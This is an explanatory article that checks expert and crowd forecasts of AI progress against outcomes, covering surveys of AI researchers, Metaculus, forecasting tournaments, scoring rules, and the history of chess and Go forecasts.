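# Has AI progress beaten expert forecasts? The record, domain by domain

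## The claim, and how to check a forecast against what happened

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some ability, or how capable and widely used it will be by some date. The practice is nearly as old as the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's pioneers, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 39, and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists their forecast. For a long time such predictions came from prominent individuals. Since 2016 researchers have also surveyed thousands of AI scientists and run forecasting tournaments, and enough of the predicted dates have now passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

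The popular answer is that AI keeps advancing faster than experts predicted. The writer Benjamin Todd makes a strong version of this claim in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He argues that he and nearly every group of forecasters expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, and that company leaders were the main exception.

Many people believe the reverse. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. But two of the forecasts Ball singles out, an end to all disease in a decade or so and a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, run to the mid-2030s, so it is too early to call them wrong, though they may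 be ill-founded. *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future* (Hong, 2026) makes an older form of the complaint, that the age of intelligent machines is always a few years off, as it was for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970.

*Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, compared AI researchers' 2016 predictions with the state of AI after ChatGPT's release and judged the researchers "just right."

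Much of this disagreement comes from people looking at different forecasts. Todd is mostly referring to predictions made in 2024 and 2025 about what AI systems can do, Ball to the industry's promises and warnings, and the *Asterisk* article covers 32 specific tasks in one survey. We call a forecast an undershoot if it expected less progress than occurred, or expected it later, and an overshoot if it expected more progress, or expected it earlier.

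### Whose forecasts count

AI researchers are the obvious experts, and the largest body of their forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They know the technology but may not be good at forecasting it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Only 7.6% of those who answered in 2023 had given a great deal of thought to when machines would match people at everything.

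Superforecasters, by contrast, earned the title by being unusually accurate in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and most of them follow AI as interested outsiders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding paper of a repeated survey known as LEAP, cites evidence that their accuracy in geopolitics persists over several years. That is a good reason to listen to them about elections, but a weaker reason to listen to them about AI, where the past few years may be a poor guide to the next few.

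Forecasts also come from crowds on prediction platforms such as Metaculus, founded by the research scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. Its members post probabilities and build up track records, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. Company leaders make forecasts too. They see unreleased systems before anyone else does, but they also have products to sell and investors to keep. Ball, for one, still thinks many of them are sincere. Other forecasts come from sceptics with technical careers, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has published a yearly scorecard of predictions with dates attached since 2018.

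### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast needs a date, a probability and a test of success. Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", and by 1978 that forecast had failed. "The Intelligence Age is a few years away" can never be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. Some dated forecasts can be wrong in only one direction. Brooks often writes "no earlier than" a given year, which an early arrival would refute but a delay would not.

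Most published forecasts give a median, the date by which a forecaster, or the middle member of a group, thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median alone can mislead. In 2016 the researchers surveyed for ESPAI gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025, where the term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who knew only the median would have called an arrival in 2025 a 36-year error, even though the researchers had given a 10% chance of arrival by then. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting the spread for this reason. It summarises the researchers' views on automating all tasks or occupations as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

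The wording of a question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, the group asked for years put even odds on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the group asked for probabilities put even odds on it within 34. Since wording alone can change a survey forecast by a factor of two, a miss smaller than that doesn't deserve much weight.

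In practice, the hardest part of checking a forecast is deciding whether AI has succeeded at the task. ESPAI respondents estimate when a task will be "feasible", which means that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that directly, because labs may not have tried some tasks, or may have succeeded without announcing it. Levermore (2023) reviewed the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and judged that AI had managed ten of them by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to fifteen.

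Forecasters who grade their own predictions have extra leeway. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the AI critic Gary Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The leeway can also lower a forecaster's score. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) loosened an old test to count taxis with remote human helpers as driverless, which made his prediction easier to refute.

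### Three ways to score one

The simplest way to check a forecast is to look at the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), superforecasters and domain experts (people who work professionally on the subject) estimated when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

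One result like that proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Averages over several questions are better evidence, and over the tournament's four AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems) the figures were 9.7% and 24.6%. A low average isn't necessarily a sign of poor forecasting, because a forecaster who spreads belief evenly over ten possible score ranges gives only 10% to whichever one occurs. The averages are most useful for comparing people who answered the same questions, and here the domain experts did better, with the higher average.

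Over many forecasts one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30% happen. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time, so lower is better. Suppose someone gives three milestones 80%, 30% and 10%, and the ones at 80% and 10% happen. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their average is 0.31. This is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, because of the large miss on the milestone they put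 at 10%.

Calibration alone is a poor guide to which forecasters are worth listening to. If four of ten milestones arrive, a forecaster who gave all ten a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped you tell which ones to expect. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to the four that arrived and 10% to the six that didn't is less well calibrated, since everything at 70% happened, but is far more useful and has a Brier score of 0.042. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that calibration has this problem and that Brier scores put too much weight on questions where the event usually happens.

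The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. In the XPT, for example, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The score also doesn't show whether forecasts were too early or too late, since either error could produce a 0.3. To test for this, Levermore took the 2016 researchers' forecasts, which scored 0.21 on the 32 tasks, and rescored them as if the researchers had expected every wait to be 1.5 times longer, then 1.5 times shorter. Both versions did worse, at about 0.27 and 0.29, which suggests that as of early 2023 the researchers had no strong tendency to predict too early or too late. The method was rough, because it rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the researchers had stated, but the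 idea is sound.

For direction there is the pace ratio:

$$\text{pace ratio} = \frac{\text{predicted wait}}{\text{actual wait}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the milestone came early. Simon and Newell's chess forecast has a ratio of 10/39, or about 0.26. The median researcher surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write good simple Python code in ten years. Levermore judged that it could do so by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, so the ratio for that forecast is at least 1.5.

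The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a closely related measure to grade *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though this varied widely by metric.

Until a milestone is reached, we know only the minimum length of the actual wait. If a forecaster predicted five years and ten have passed, the ratio of predicted to actual wait could end up anywhere between 0 and 0.5. After twenty years, the upper limit falls to 0.25. This limit is useful only once the predicted date has passed. If a forecaster predicted twenty years and only five have passed, the ratio must be below 4, which rules out almost nothing.

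The ratio can mislead in two ways. It exaggerates errors on short forecasts, so a two-year delay gives a ratio of 0.33 for a one-year forecast but 0.94 for a thirty-year forecast. A plain average of ratios is also biased towards "early". If one milestone takes a quarter of the forecast time (a ratio of 4) and another takes four times the forecast time (0.25), the average is 2.1, even though the two errors are the same size.

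### Counting only what has already happened

The most serious source of error is the choice of milestones. Suppose that in 2020 a well-calibrated panel considers ten milestones and gives each a median arrival date of 2050 and a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. The panel therefore expects one of the ten to arrive by 2026. If one does, the outcome matches the panel's forecast.

Now suppose a journalist in 2026 lists the milestones that AI has reached and looks up what the experts forecast. The list has one entry, which the experts forecast for 2050 and which arrived in 2026. They were off by 24 years, a pace ratio of 5. Their forecast for 2026 has a Brier score of 0.81 on that entry alone and 0.09 on all ten milestones. The scores differ only because the journalist left out the nine milestones that, as the panel thought likely, had not arrived.

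Lehmann (2025) names the trap in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. The paper simulates a forecaster who knows the exact odds of 100,000 events, then checks the results at ten points in time. At every check before the last due date, this perfect forecaster seemed to have set the odds too low. The effect also appears in real data. Of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 (1.7%) had resolved before their scheduled date. Including those few questions raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

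The distortion can be much larger with AI questions because so many of them have distant dates. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) looked at 41 questions about when some AI event would occur. Seven had resolved, six of them early and five of those very early, which on its own suggests that forecasters greatly underestimated progress. Dillon also checked how many of all 41 events the community had expected by that time. Eleven had at least a 25% chance of having happened, and adding up the lowest probabilities consistent with Dillon's groupings gives an expected count of nearly six, compared with the four that had happened. If anything, the forecasters had expected too much, though the numbers are small and one of the events counted as not having happened was in dispute.

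Lehmann's remedy is to drop every forecast whose date is still in the future, even if the event has already happened. Applied strictly to AI, that would exclude some of the most remarkable events of the past two years. It is better to keep those forecasts and count them separately from forecasts whose dates have passed. Forecasts are also easier to check when they give probabilities for several dates, as the hypothetical panel's did. The panel's "10% by 2026" can be scored across all ten milestones in 2026, even though its median date is 2050.

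Even a full count has limits because, as Dillon points out, AI milestones are not independent, since one advance can bring several at once. If the ten milestones were independent, three or more would arrive by 2026 about 7% of the time, but a cluster of related early arrivals is weaker evidence against a panel than the same number of unrelated ones.

The opposite selection is just as easy to make. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists forecasts that have failed and forecasts still open. It leaves out forecasts that came true, so nobody can use it to work out how often AI forecasts fail. A collection of missed deadlines will also over-represent the boldest forecasters, because a forecast of 2020 can already have proved too early, while a forecast of 2060 cannot.

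### A score, an ability and a product in use

Even if the dates and probabilities are in order, it matters whether the forecast was about a benchmark score, a demonstrated ability or widespread use. A high benchmark score shows that a system can do the tasks in that test. A demonstrated ability is broader and means that the system has done the real job at least once, under conditions people accept as fair. Widespread use means that many people or firms rely on the system.

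Progress on a benchmark may not bring the same progress in ability, and ability may not lead to use. Todd expected a wider gap than there turned out to be between solving hard mathematics problems with known answers, like those in a benchmark, and finding something new. Brooks thinks most forecasts go wrong on the second gap, between ability and use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread once it works, and that technologies which reshaped the economy took over 50 years of deployment at scale. For instance, programmers began developing the free operating system Linux in 1991, and Brooks dates its adoption by Microsoft to 2012. These cases are hand-picked, but they show that a forecaster can predict an ability too late and its effects too early.

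ESPAI asks about ability, and its definition of high-level machine intelligence ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents may not keep the two separate. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but they did not give the automation of every occupation a 50% chance of being feasible until 2116. Both questions came with the same instruction, and an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of almost 70 years. Anyone who calls these forecasts too slow or too fast therefore has to say which of the two they mean.

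Forecasts of how widely AI will be used need a stated measure, separate from any measure of capability. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Revenue and public attention are both signs of AI spreading into ordinary life, so whether the respondents underestimated that spread depends on which one is measured. Todd predicted far too slow progress in mathematics but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

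## What surveys, tournaments and prediction platforms show overall

### The field's first decades

The idea that AI experts always promise too much comes mainly from the field's first two decades. Muehlhauser (2016) checked this for the Open Philanthropy Project by reading histories of AI and tracing famous predictions to their sources. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, when several leading figures expected machines to match people within a few decades. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years, so the predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

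One of the most quoted failures in AI forecasting may have been made up by a journalist. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused Darrach of making up quotations. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and in services that involve meeting customers, and Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI in today's sense. The prediction was still far too early, since the machines of 1980 couldn't do most human work at any price.

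The best evidence on what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. No such computer existed by 2022, so about three-fifths of the respondents had expected it too early. That overshoot is much milder than the famous quotations suggest, and nobody asked the respondents how sure they were.

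After about 1973 most researchers became careful. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where they warned each other about inflated expectations. Muehlhauser found only three from 1971 to 1992 among 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI. Three groups made 46 of the 65 forecasts: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close circle of futurists from the 1990s (18) and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). Most early papers on AI gave no timetable, so the surviving forecasts probably over-represent confident people.

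The usual story is true of a few prominent people over about 17 years. That is a weak reason to discount the forecasts that thousands of researchers have given since 2016.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

ESPAI began in 2016 with 352 respondents, according to Asterisk. It covered high-level machine intelligence and the 32 narrow tasks that Levermore later scored. Levermore used the answers of respondents who gave the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the task, Levermore compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after it.

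The researchers had given one task a chance above 90%, seven a chance of 50% to 89%, twenty a chance of 10% to 49%, and four less than 10%. Levermore estimated that these forecasts implied about nine successes, and ten were judged to have happened. The Brier score was 0.21. Lengthening or shortening every predicted wait by a factor of 1.5 made the score clearly worse. A factor of 1.2 would have worsened it to 0.25 for longer waits and 0.24 for shorter ones.

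Someone who knew in advance that AI would manage ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ten, could have given each a 31% chance and scored about 0.215. The researchers' 0.21 is only slightly better, so they deserve most of the credit for getting the overall pace right and less for knowing which tasks would come first. They did know something about the order. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, though this was a single shuffle.

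The researchers' forecasts also erred in both directions, and the total came out right because tasks AI did earlier than expected offset those it did later. Levermore judged that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The individual forecasts show the same pattern. AI had done four of the eight tasks given at least even odds of being feasible by the cut-off, but not the other four, which were three video-game tasks and folding laundry. It had also done six of the 24 tasks given lower odds, and five of those six involved speech, text or code.

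Levermore describes the work as a quickly produced blog post, and cautions that the verdicts were partly subjective and that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty. The median forecast was ten years or less for 28 of the 32 tasks, but only eight of those median dates had passed by the 2023 cut-off. The other 20 have passed since, so a verdict of "about right" from early 2023 covers only the forecasts with the earliest dates, which were the easier part of the test.

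The wording of the questions also affected these forecasts. In 2016, researchers asked to name years gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 27.5% chance. Levermore compared the two wordings on ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts on five, the same forecasts on three and earlier ones on two.

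The way analysts combine the answers also matters. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and took the average, separately for the question about all tasks and the one about all occupations. This is how the 50% date moved over three surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks (high-level machine intelligence) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
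| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

A 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts merged the two questions and took the median respondent instead of the average. The 2023 answers then gave a 50% chance that all tasks or occupations could be automated by 2073. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" relies on only one of the two questions and one way of averaging the answers.

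The change between surveys is more informative than any single date, because the method stayed nearly the same. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved by only one year. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions, so the new respondents don't explain the drop. By changing their estimate so much in about 15 months, researchers in effect acknowledged that they had underestimated the pace of progress.

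But they revised their forecasts for most specific tasks much less. Over the same period, the 50% dates for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. The big revision was to the forecast for the distant, general goal, which can't yet be checked against an outcome.

The series continued with a fourth survey in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part that December, and that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

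### Metaculus and the argument over "chance"

Far more Metaculus questions have resolved, because they usually run for months rather than decades. The earliest detailed study, from July 2021, covered 64 resolved AI questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, summarizes its conclusion as weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Besides the date questions discussed earlier, the study examined 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a deadline. The median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. A total that low would occur only about 2.5% of the time if the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent. The questions weren't independent, and most ran for less than three months, so the evidence is weak.

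In early 2023 another analyst argued that Metaculus's AI forecasts were close to chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Metaculus replied with its own study of every resolved AI question on the site, of which 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked for a number or a date. On the yes-or-no questions, the community forecast scored 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to members with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

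Is 0.207 near chance? Metaculus's argument starts from the fact that even a perfect forecaster can't score zero on uncertain events. If an event has a true probability $p$, a forecaster who knows this and says so will on average score

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is above 0.207 whenever $p$ lies between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation where every community forecast was exactly right about the odds, the score came out worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the score is compatible with excellent forecasts on hard questions.

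Even fairly ordinary forecasters can beat a constant forecast of 50%, because most questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" resolve to no. In the 2021 set, where 11 of 41 developments happened, a forecaster who gave 27% every time would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.203. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that much of the community's lead over a coin flip could come from a general sense that most things don't happen on schedule.

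For questions with a numerical answer, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats the forecast as an answer to every question of the form "will the result be $x$ or less?" and averages the Brier scores over all of them:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

$F(x)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of $x$ or less, $y$ is the actual result, and the indicator term is 1 if $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The question's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range, a gap too large to be due to luck. The company is evaluating its own platform, but the numbers are simple enough for outsiders to check against the site's data.

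Prieto reached a less favorable verdict on a different set of questions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with prize money and 111 questions, with time horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Prieto used a logarithmic score, where higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly across the possible answers gets zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". An earlier, smaller series with top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.77.

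Both analyses found that the crowd did better than an even spread, but they differ on the margin, partly because they used different scoring rules. The CRPS penalty for a bad forecast can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so a few confident misses can outweigh many good forecasts. In a reply to readers, one of the researchers behind the Metaculus study noted that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions. Prieto similarly found that when a tournament forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to land in the bottom tenth of the predicted range than anywhere else below the median.

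Prieto found no sign that the forecasts were too high or too low across all the questions. Within individual subjects, though, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, but that difference could have been chance. Prieto doubted that these results showed fast progress in the laboratory with slower effects outside it, because the computing questions were mostly about supercomputers that do little AI work, and counts of papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions had also come due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

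### The 2022 tournament

Unlike Metaculus, the XPT allows named kinds of forecaster to be compared on the same questions, and on subjects other than AI. It ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

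Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst of the tournament's groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, both groups lost to very simple rules. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* tests one rule that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Such rules do well on rare events and slow-moving quantities, so a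 trend line might not have won on the AI questions alone.

Both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the XPT. Across four benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%, and their probability was higher on every benchmark. On their own, these AI results would suggest that careful forecasters are too cautious about new technology.

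The climate questions count against that, because the same tournament's forecasters expected much more progress in green technology than occurred. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50.

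The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better result on AI may therefore be due more to optimism that happened to be right than to knowledge of the subject, but 38 questions are too few to tell.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Most of the questions were about benchmark scores a year ahead, and the respondents did well on them. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, identifies one clear miss, on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI inferred two likely causes from the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some hadn't extended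 the existing trend. Others thought labs would hold back high scores to avoid attention from people worried about cyberattacks, so their forecasts were as much about what labs would publish as about what AI could do.

LEAP is the most ambitious attempt so far to keep a continuing record of expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in 2025 with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US work hours, about four times the level at the time, and use 7% of US electricity, about seven times the level at the time. The median forecast also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel answers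 questions about nearer dates too, so some of its forecasts can be checked long before 2040.

The panel's early forecasts have mostly been too low. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of that year, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

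A 2026 survey round covered AI time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public for the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey, so all three groups expected it to at least double within the year, but progress was faster than they forecast. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours by April.

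Todd used results like these to rank groups of forecasters in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had been the most accurate, though Todd considered them a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, which is a pace ratio between 1 and 0.33. "A little" is an understatement at the slow end of that range, where the wait was three times as long as promised. Todd also rates the *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

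The XPT supports part of this ranking, since its superforecasters also did worse on AI than its domain experts, over a longer period and on questions fixed in advance. But the order isn't stable. In the LEAP round on time horizons, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

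The ranking is also based on only a few closely related questions. Most of them depend on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so a group that got this right would do well on nearly all of them. Todd's own formal record has only five forecasts, of which three fell within the stated range and two were much too slow. Todd was also writing in October about several forecasts for the end of December. Because a record score can rise but not fall, such a forecast could already have proved too low by then, but not yet too high.

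## Games

A computer won at Go about a decade before some experts expected it to, but AI didn't beat the forecasts for chess or for most of the game tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. People often cite games as the field where AI always beats the forecasts, mainly because of the Go result.

### Chess

Simon and Newell's chess forecast was one of four that Simon presented in a 1957 talk. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same period, a computer would find and prove an important new theorem, and a computer would compose music that critics took seriously. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

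Only the chess forecast has a clear test, since people can argue about which theorems are important and which music is good. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Counting from the talk instead of its publication in 1958 makes the wait about 40 years and lowers the pace ratio from 0.26 to 0.25.

The optimism arose partly because early researchers, according to a history of the field quoted by Muehlhauser, expected the principles behind great chess to underlie all intelligent behaviour. Deep Blue's engineers instead relied on fast search and a great deal of expert chess knowledge, little of which carried over to anything else.

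Rapaport and Simon discussed the forecast by email in 1998, the year after Deep Blue's victory (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would have made them again for the same reasons. His assessment is hard to defend, at least for chess.

Later chess forecasts both underestimated and overestimated progress. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won, according to Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1984 a panel of experts couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. In January 1988 Kasparov said there was "no way" a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, as Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recount. Their machine, Deep Thought, beat one about ten months later. Soon afterwards the computer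 scientist Hans Berliner predicted, according to the newspaper column *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years, but it took eight.

The closest thing to a survey also dates from 1989, when 43 computer scientists and strong players at a computer chess championship estimated when a computer would beat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, reports a mean of 2005, excluding answers of "never", and a median of around 2000. The median gives a pace ratio of about 1.4, meaning progress was somewhat faster than the median forecast.

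A simple trend line did about as well. In 1986 Levy extrapolated chess programs' ratings since 1967 and forecast 1994, three years too early. Robert Hyatt, who wrote chess programs, did much worse. He answered 2000 in the 1989 survey, but by March 1993 he had moved his forecast to between 2010 and 2020.

Hyatt's reason was that programs couldn't tell whether a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way and no friendly pawns beside it would win the game or become a burden. Hyatt thought this weakness was too serious against a player like Kasparov, unless a program could search so far ahead that its tactics became overwhelming. Hyatt was right about the weakness but overestimated how much it mattered. Four years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov without judging positions as a person does.

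### Go

After Deep Blue's win, sceptics pointed to Go as the harder test. The astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat people at Go (Smithsonian Magazine, *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*), but a computer did so 19 years later.

There were good reasons to expect a long wait before computers mastered Go. The July 2014 IEEE Spectrum article *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* explains that a chess player has about 40 possible moves each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250, and that Go games last much longer. A chess program can also estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces and their positions, but nobody had found a comparably simple way to evaluate a Go board.

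Around 2004, Jonathan Schaeffer, a veteran of game-playing AI who co-wrote the article, thought a computer would not beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime. By 2014 he thought it might happen soon. The reason was Monte Carlo tree search, a method researchers began applying to Go around 2005. The program plays many random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each first move leads to a win, and explores the promising moves further. It therefore never has to evaluate an unfinished game. By 2014 the best programs played like very strong amateurs.

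Even people who knew this method could go badly wrong. In August 2008 a program called MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a head start of nine stones, and Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, worked out how long it would take to win without one. Doubling the computing power let MoGo win 63% of games against its former self, an improvement worth about half a stone. Each full stone therefore needed four times the computing power, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim expected a hard game at eight stones, so the estimate was

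$$8 \text{ stones} \times 4 \text{ years per stone} = 32 \text{ years}$$

which meant 2040. Hearn was surprised, because ten years seemed more reasonable intuitively. Better algorithms, Hearn guessed, might shorten the wait by a decade. In fact DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, beat one of the world's best players less than eight years later. The intuitive answer was much closer than the calculation.

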